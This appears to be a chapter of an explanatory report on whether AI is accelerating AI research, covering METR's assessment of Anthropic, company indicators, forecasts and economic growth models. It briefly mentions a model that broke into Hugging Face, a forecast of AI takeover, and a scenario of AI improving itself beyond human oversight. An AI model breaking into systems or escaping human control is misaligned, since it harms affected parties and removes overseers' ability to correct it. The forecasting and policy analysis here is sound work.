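An AI company's own records bear more directly than controlled tests on whether AI is speeding up its own development. They cover the whole research process, including hiring, waiting for computers and ideas that fail, rather than one task at a time. Outsiders rarely see these records. The fullest account so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

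### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that during METR's visit Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to those models.

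Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were far from certain, and they would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of their case depends mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how Anthropic combines results for about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then divide the later slope by the earlier one. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

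The true uncertainty is wider than the interval, because the interval accounts only for errors in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. The 1.9 figure is therefore evidence only about Anthropic, not the whole industry.

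Unreleased models strengthen the case that the rate of progress has changed. With public models alone, the data could reflect a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived, followed by a return to the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the newer internal models rule this out, and reports that they raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Some specialists had expected much less, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

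### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but thinks factors other than AI mattered a good deal in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of it was due to AI.

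Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. The redactions cover some of the evidence METR used to choose between competing explanations, details of what else contributed in late 2025, and an analysis of several specific bottlenecks. METR reported no sign of a significant bottleneck over the next twelve months, but readers cannot verify this. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", so even the full version might not settle the matter.

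The pseudonymous outside writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI and Anthropic may have had the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic getting it a year later. OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and then stayed at the new rate. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. This explanation fits the public scores about as well as METR's does, and it would account for the lower figure across all developers. It doesn't account for what researchers told METR about their work, though faster work need not have been the main cause of Anthropic's speed-up.

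In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI helped but thinks METR gives it too much credit. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli focuses on the compute used to run experiments. In the model he uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If experiment compute stayed the same, research labour would have to rise about 3.5-fold to double the rate of progress. If that compute doubled too, doubling labour would be enough. A company whose researchers had more ideas to test would have good reason to buy more compute, and Tadepalli calculates that the extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half, though outsiders can't easily check this.

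A mixture is also possible. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on the same forum, fits METR's data with a jump at Mythos Preview and a slope about 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep afterwards. On this reading, Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice that old rate only recently.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Anthropic had already published several indicators of its own. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent in early 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI.

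All three can overstate progress. The share of code written by AI doesn't show how much the code matters or how long a person would have taken to write it. Counting lines gives longer code more credit, and Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have spent four years of an engineer's time on them, so they didn't save four years of work on the next model.

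Anthropic also thought the true gain in March was somewhat below the fourfold estimate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a literal fourfold gain very unlikely. It would require AI to be as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work, including thinking and meetings, in each hour. Shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI at about 1.6 times.

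Staff surveys can also mislead in the other direction. In February 2026, Anthropic used one to support its claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed about the risk but objected that the survey was small and badly framed, and that it offered too few answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks its staff gave it in May 2026, a rise of 50 percentage points in six months. This comes closer to measuring research than counting lines of code does. But another copy of Claude judged the sessions. Staff also choose which tasks to give Claude, so the tasks in May may have been of a different kind from those in November.

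Even an accurate measure of faster coding would overstate the effect on research if other work took as long as before. Suppose a researcher spends half of each week writing code and half waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next. If AI made the coding eight times faster, a week's work would take a little over half a week, and output would rise about 1.8 times. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, output would only double, because the other work would still take half a week.

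Using several standard economic models, Thomas Kwa of METR concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers (Kwa 2026). Anthropic's engineers had increased their output of code eightfold. He argued that they could not have more than doubled it if each piece of code required a fixed amount of other work and that work had taken half their time. Kwa assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. If engineers now write code for ideas they would once have rejected at the planning stage, they can produce eight times as much code without learning much faster.

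By October, staff in informal Slack polls thought Anthropic's best internal model made them about twelve times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if the twelvefold figure were right, it would measure how much faster people did their own work, whereas METR's twofold estimate is of how much faster the models improved.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

OpenAI published a similar set of measurements in September. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. Some teams held office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell so far that one team stopped.

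People were still closely involved. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that when agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, in more than half of cases someone had to step in at least once. High-level planning made up a very small part of the agents' output. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI had also acquired much more compute, so the record can't be attributed to AI alone. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI believes that agents are meaningfully accelerating research, but expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these indicators.

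OpenAI's November update shows that the agents' performance is still uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without help, they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a finished model. If the next system needs that software, people will have to write or correct it, which may delay the whole project.

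Google DeepMind's experience is the best evidence that AI can write most of a company's code without significantly speeding up its progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) described an October report in which the company found no significant acceleration. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index kept rising at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

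*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) covers an interview from a few weeks later in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. This seems to conflict with the earlier statement, but the two may be compatible. As Naam argues, developers may need better AI just to maintain their pace as the work gets harder, so AI could be responsible for much of a steady rate of progress. Kavukcuoglu may also have been referring to work done after the October report. Neither explanation would show that Google DeepMind's progress is accelerating.

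### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous abilities in its models, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the acceleration must plausibly be due to AI automating the research rather than to faster growth in compute or other resources.

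In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in a private version, where its central estimate was just below 2 and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. One of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

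In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said the decision did not rest on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this, since expecting a doubling is enough. The announcement is therefore a forecast and does not show that Anthropic has measured a doubling.

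Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. But METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall progress. Someone could accept METR's number and still doubt that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at open-ended work.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She first asked how much faster researchers must be working if Anthropic's overall pace of progress has doubled. Part of that progress comes from larger training runs, which have not been growing faster than before. Software must therefore be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for the overall pace to double, though Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

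If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, and only labour increases, doubling the rate of software progress takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that researchers now do ten days' work in a day. This is close to the twelvefold figure from the Slack polls, but both numbers are so uncertain that the agreement could be a coincidence. If Anthropic also expanded its compute for experiments, as Tadepalli suspects, a much smaller speed-up in researchers' work would produce the same result.

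Cotra then supposed that each speed-up helps bring about the next. On that assumption, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

By her own method, the assumption requires AI to give researchers roughly five times as much help as they needed for the first doubling, even before ideas get harder to find. The range of 2.5 to 3 corresponds to software having supplied two-thirds to half of past progress. If training compute kept growing at the old rate, software would have to improve 5.5 to 7 times as fast as it originally did to raise the overall pace from twice the old rate to four times. Squaring those figures gives a labour speed-up of about 30 to 49 times. A fivefold increase isn't absurd, since staff estimates rose from fourfold in March to twelvefold in October, but those estimates came from different polls and may be wrong by a large factor.

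Tom Davidson examined each step of the same loop. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that modest gains on the capability index produce a lot of extra research labour, which makes compounding more likely. The findings also count against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, on which extra labour hardly helps unless compute grows faster too. Davidson finds a milder view more plausible, on which a shortage of compute would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. One year at double the old pace isn't enough to test that. Some improvements may also work only in very large models, so software progress would slow if training runs stopped growing. He concludes that an explosion is more likely than he had thought but "far from inevitable".

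### One doubling or a runaway loop

A single doubling of the pace of progress can lead to very different futures. Each stage in the table covers progress that would have taken two years at the old pace. The first stage takes one year, as METR's estimate implies for the year to October 2026.

| What happens after the first stage | Pace in each stage, compared with the old pace | Time for twenty years of old-pace progress |
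|---|---|---|
| The pace stays doubled | 2, 2, 2, 2, ... | 10 years |
| Each increase in pace is half the size of the one before | 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75, ... | 5.8 years |
| The pace doubles again in every stage | 2, 4, 8, 16, ... | 2 years |

Only the last row describes a runaway loop. In the middle row, AI also keeps improving AI, but progress never exceeds four times the old pace. In the top row, the doubling might come from a lasting gain from AI or from a better training method. Either way, Anthropic would make as much progress in a decade as it would have made in twenty years at the old pace, which might or might not be enough to produce superintelligence.

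All three rows are identical for the first year, so we cannot tell from METR's estimate which one we are in. The estimate also relies on a fit of only two straight lines, which can show that the later line is steeper but not whether progress is still speeding up.

The next year should be more informative. Anthropic will complete its next two years' worth of progress by about April 2027 if the pace doubles again, by about June if the increases are shrinking as in the middle row, and by about October if the pace stays constant. The index's estimate for the first year ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so it may not be precise enough to distinguish April from June. It is more likely to distinguish April from October, though outsiders would also need to know whether Anthropic had simply bought much more compute for its experiments.

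## What researchers and forecasters expect

METR's findings don't settle whether runaway progress will happen, so any date for superintelligence still depends on judgement. Researchers and forecasters have given answers ranging from "already" to the second half of the century, partly because they are answering different questions.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were at universities, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

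Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Field and colleagues don't say how many thought an intelligence explosion was plausible. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but sixteen gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, and eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path from current systems to automated research, while university researchers more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher expected change to be gradual and easy to observe.

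The interviewees had several explanations for this divide. A former company researcher said that people inside had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. A PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others pointed out that believers tend to join the companies, and that companies dependent on investors have reason to exaggerate. These explanations could all be true, so we can't tell from the divide which group is right.

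The interviews also cannot show how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and 25 accepted. Ten of the 25 came through personal recommendations or contacts from an AI safety training programme, and recruiting this way probably favours people who already take the idea seriously. The definition given to interviewees also described an explosion as "exponential growth", which is less than the singularity thesis requires.

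### What the large surveys asked

In 2023, AI Impacts asked a much larger group of machine learning researchers about an intelligence explosion. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, 53% of respondents thought one was at least 50% likely. The institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, quotes the survey's definition of an explosion as a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years, once AI does most research and development. The definition gives no date for that automation, so a respondent could agree and still not expect it until 2080. It also covers technology in general, which would require laboratories and factories to speed up as well as software.

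The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a more recent survey, held in April and May 2026. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and other experts, along with "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting world events. One question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI at roughly human level. In this survey, AGI meant a commercially available system that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, for no more than five times the cost.

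The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, their median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 estimate leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Combining the two answers gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. Superintelligence is more demanding than AGI, so the typical expert should put its chance of arriving by the mid-2030s below 20%, unless a company kept it private or it cost too much to run.

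Yet the same experts expect AI to matter a great deal by 2040. On average, they gave a 35% chance that its impact would be comparable to that of electricity, 24% to that of agriculture and 11% to that of the rise of humans. The last two add up to 35%, well above the chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the gap is because these figures are averages and the AGI figures are medians. But it is also consistent to expect AI to transform society before it matches the best professionals at nearly everything, as the more patient digital optimists do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a later round, in which the panel's forecasts for rapid AI progress included a ten-year rise in life expectancy.

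Small differences in wording can change what an answer means. In 2025, the institute asked panellists what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been "rapid". The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. These are different claims, because someone certain that progress would be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed this out.

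### The joint paper of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers published the most prominent statement yet that an intelligence explosion might be near. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

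In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that AI is on track to do most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research work done by AI with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They estimate that if AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least several million such researchers.

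They project that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if r, the returns to research effort, stayed at its estimated levels after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared. Estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9.

Chan and colleagues are much more cautious in the rest of the paper. They call the evidence "preliminary and sometimes mixed" and say that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to start an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. They think the evidence on compute could go either way. They have only indirect evidence about tasks that resist automation, and no direct evidence on whether long training runs would slow the loop. They also accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.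 They give no probability or date for an explosion. The closest they come is a "tentative" extrapolation that AI will be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

The long list of names adds less evidence than it may seem to, because Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who co-wrote the paper, also made Forethought's estimates of r, and the discussion of compute relies on Whitfill and Wu. The paper still shows that senior people inside and outside the companies consider the possibility serious enough to need government action. Commercial interest is a poor explanation for that, since the paper recommends that governments consider mandatory reporting, outside auditors and ways to pause research, which would all burden Pachocki's and Clark's employers.

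### Similar dates for different events

Sam Altman said in July that we were already in the singularity. Two academics, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, replied in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They pointed out that a model's internal numbers are fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the break-in. People would have to start another training run to make it smarter. Riemer and Peter also denied that human and machine intelligence lie on a single scale on which one could simply overtake the other.

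The first point is a good answer to Altman, because people still start and direct the process. But it has little bearing on the next ten years. A model can be part of a self-improvement loop without changing itself while it runs. It only has to help build a better successor, and AI already does some of that work. The second point is a fair warning against relying on single scores. Still, researchers could show that an AI exceeded people in virtually every field by testing it one field at a time.

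Altman and Clark both previously described these advances as further off. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* quotes Altman's 2024 suggestion that superintelligence could arrive "in a few thousand days", which would put it around the early 2030s. It also quotes Clark writing in October 2025 that "we are not yet at 'self-improving AI'". A year later, Clark told economists that the singularity had begun.

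Other well-known researchers made forecasts in late 2026 that sound alike but concern different events:

- **Demis Hassabis**, a founder of DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.
- **Shane Legg**, another founder, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, Digg reported in November. As the name suggests, this is a lower bar.
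- **Paul Christiano**, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's report of a lecture in November.

None of these is a forecast of an intelligence explosion. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, treats superintelligence as a further step after human-level AI. Christiano's forecast is about people losing control, which is a separate question.

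People inside AI companies know the most about the companies' progress, but they also gain the most from appearing to be ahead. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and must manage investors' expectations. Outsiders have less commercial interest in the forecasts, but they also have less information. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from the companies.

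### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known detailed forecast of an intelligence explosion. It tells the story of a fictional company called OpenBrain. In 2025, AI agents look impressive but often bungle their tasks. By the start of 2027, AI can do research under human direction. During that year it takes over the coding, then whole research programmes, and finally improves itself faster than people can follow, until it becomes superintelligent. The story has two endings, one in which the company slows down and one in which it races on.

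The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. Many readers mistook 2027 for the date by which the authors thought AGI more likely than not. The most likely year can be much earlier than the median when a forecaster sees a small chance in each of many distant years.

So far, events have mostly followed the scenario, but at a slower pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted speed, and later raised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, the events set in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In April 2026, the separate *AI 2027 Tracker* rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four as behind. The rest were only emerging or too early to test. Revenue has grown faster than predicted. The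 scenario gave the largest AI company annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic's was about $65 billion that month.

These grades mostly cover predictions about the period before the intelligence explosion. Someone who expected fast but steady progress could have made many of the same predictions for 2025 and 2026. The two views diverge in 2027, when the scenario predicts runaway progress in AI research.

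In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported only slightly earlier dates than before (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They had also begun to rely less on METR's time horizon, because it was unclear what horizon, if any, would show that AI could replace a company's programmers. Their forecast moved much further after METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI was now speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would choose, working without human researchers, over a team of the world's best researchers working without AI.

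Before this, Kokotajlo had been the most bullish of the group, giving a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. One report therefore moved the forecast by about a year, and the new date is only as reliable as METR's very uncertain estimate of how much AI contributed. The group warns that the post may contain modelling errors because it was published in a hurry, but doubts that any would undermine the conclusion.

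### Which way past forecasts missed

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests of its ability. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as events they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen.

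| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | about 2054 | OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November |
| AI scores 33% on a set of hard coding problems (median panel expert, late 2025) | end of 2030 | GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed |
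| AI scores 97% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics (Todd, August 2025) | 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together earn at a rate of $90 billion a year (superforecasters) | end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The coding result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that 33% meant only five problems out of fifteen, so that miss was less dramatic than it looks. The mathematics forecast was wrong by nearly three decades. Todd was also far too cautious about mathematics, giving a 7% chance by December 2027.

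Todd gives two reasons for these mistakes, both from his own forecasts. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as tiny, when on an exponential trend it is as large a step as 10% to 20%. A company researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 assumed that METR's time horizon would keep doubling every four months and guessed that 40 hours was about five doublings away. That implied a date of spring 2027, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 40 hours by November 2026.

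Forecasts that AI would soon replace people have tended to err in the other direction, expecting too much too soon. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five prominent predictions by September 2026, four of them as misses. Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025, Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code by then, and Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The sample is tiny, and the site deliberately picks attention-grabbing predictions. Amodei's prediction was also closer than its grade suggests, since Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code by May 2026. But most forecasters, including Todd, were right to expect little effect on employment or the wider economy by now.

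The panel's median date of 2050 for AGI is therefore probably too late, but we can't determine by how much from its past errors. The panel's definition of AGI covers every desk-based occupation, including work that nobody can score quickly, and AI has improved less reliably at such work than in mathematics or coding.

No one has a track record of predicting intelligence explosions. A forecaster could correctly predict that human-level AI will arrive in 2028 and still be wrong about the next five years.

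## How fast capability could change the economy

Even a correct forecast of AI's abilities would not settle how they would affect the economy, and estimates of that effect differ enormously. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) think AI that can replace workers could plausibly make the world economy grow by 30% a year, which they call explosive growth. Output would then double in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at 3% growth.

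### When more people meant faster growth

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer found that over the past million years, the growth rate had been roughly proportional to the world's population. His model produces hyperbolic growth, as Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The proposed explanation is the loop between population and technology, which works because everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, technology was most advanced in the Old World, which had the most people, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

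80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that the economy hardly grew before farming, grew by perhaps 0.1% a year after it, and passed 1% a year during the industrial revolution. Growth has been steady for the past century because population stopped rising with output, but AI workers could restart the feedback loop between output and the size of the workforce.

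Growth rates have risen a great deal in the past, which weakens the argument that faster growth would be unprecedented. But estimates of ancient output are very uncertain, and Erdil and Besiroglu allow that changes in institutions may explain more of the rise than population does. The earlier accelerations also took centuries or longer, so they are weak evidence about what can happen in ten years.

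### When output can buy workers

Today, a company can reinvest its profits in machines, but it can't manufacture people. If it doubles its machines but keeps the same workers, its output less than doubles. If it could also buy AI workers, it could double both, and its output should roughly double too.

In Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model, technology never improves, and the only change is that investment can buy AI workers. From the price of chips and a rough estimate of the brain's computing speed, they calculate that an AI worker might cost about $15,000. If each were as productive as an average American worker, the economy would grow by more than 30% a year as long as it invested at least 20% of its output, which is not unusual for a Western country. If an AI worker cost $60,000, the same growth would require investing 53% of output. The cost estimate also covers only the computing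 needed for mental work, and much of the world's work is physical.

A second model adds invention:

output = A × K^b

Here A is the level of technology and K is the stock of capital, which includes the AI workers. If doubling all the capital doubles output, b is 1. If land or some other fixed resource limits output, b is lower. Growth accelerates when r + b is above 1, where r is now the returns to research effort for the whole economy. Bloom and colleagues' data put that r at only about 0.32 for the United States, so b must be above 0.68. A loop in AI software alone needs an r above 1, but growth in the whole economy can accelerate with a much lower r because output also pays directly for more machines and workers.

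Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a more detailed model that anyone can run online. In the model, investment buys compute, compute automates a growing share of tasks, automation raises output, and the economy reinvests part of that output in AI. Chip factories take time and money to expand, and users can add a resource, such as land, that investment cannot increase. But *GATE* leaves out shortages of training data and the new kinds of work that people may invent as old ones disappear. It also assumes that an ideal planner makes the investment decisions. Users choose how much compute full automation requires, so they can use *GATE* to explore the effects of full automation but not to predict whether it will happen.

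Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation, scarce energy and a preference for goods made by people, and found none of them decisive. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century at about even. They also warned that their models extrapolate far beyond anything economists have observed. A roughly even chance by 2100 is compatible with a very small chance by the mid-2030s.

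### Factories that build more factories

If an intelligence explosion were confined to data centres, useful work for additional AI would eventually run out. 80,000 Hours imagines a world where everyone has a hundred PhDs checking every tiny decision, and another AI chip no longer earns back its cost. To keep growing, the economy would need machines that can mine, build and assemble, including machines that make more robots and chips.

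80,000 Hours suggests that mass production of robots could begin quickly, because American car factories switched to making military planes during the Second World War. The world's car factories now build about 90 million cars a year, and 80,000 Hours thinks they could make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots instead. It cites work by Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 each would raise economic growth to 30% a year. Energy would limit the number of robots before raw materials did, but 5% of the solar energy reaching Earth might run 100 trillion of them.

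The speed depends on generation time, the time a complete set of mines, power stations, chip plants and robot factories takes to build another set. If that took three years, the economy would grow by about 26% a year. If it took ten, growth would be about 7%. 80,000 Hours cites fruit flies, which can copy a brain and a tiny body in about a week, as evidence that the physical limit on generation time is very low, but fruit flies can reproduce without building a chip plant.

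People who emphasise this loop usually expect growth to accelerate over five to twenty years, without a sudden leap in software. They could be right about explosive growth even if the singularity thesis is false, because the loop requires capable robots but not superintelligence. There is little sign of the loop so far. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* estimates how much of each dollar spent on electronics goes to the owners of capital, counting every supplier along the way. If electronics factories could reproduce themselves without human labour, that share would be 100%. As of July 2026, the share was flat or falling slightly.

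### Nordhaus's six tests

If an economic singularity were approaching, economic data should show signs of it. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus defined such a singularity as growth of more than 20% a year, proposed six tests for whether one was approaching, and applied them to the United States.

In Nordhaus's model, growth depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs, especially labour. The elasticity of substitution, which Whitfill and Wu estimated for AI research, measures this. If it is below 1, better computers eventually stop mattering to growth, because production still needs people, energy and materials. Nordhaus wrote that consumers may love their iPhones, but "they cannot eat the electronic output". If the elasticity is above 1, capital takes over more and more of production and growth keeps rising.

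The difference can take a long time to show. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed number of workers and capital that became 10% more productive every year. Growth took about 70 years to become extremely rapid. Wages also rose extremely fast, even though nearly all income went to the owners of capital.

The Stanford lab updated the tests in July 2026. It dropped three of them and added new indicators.

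| Test | Nordhaus's result | Stanford update |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous, close to 1 | Dropped, too hard to measure regularly |
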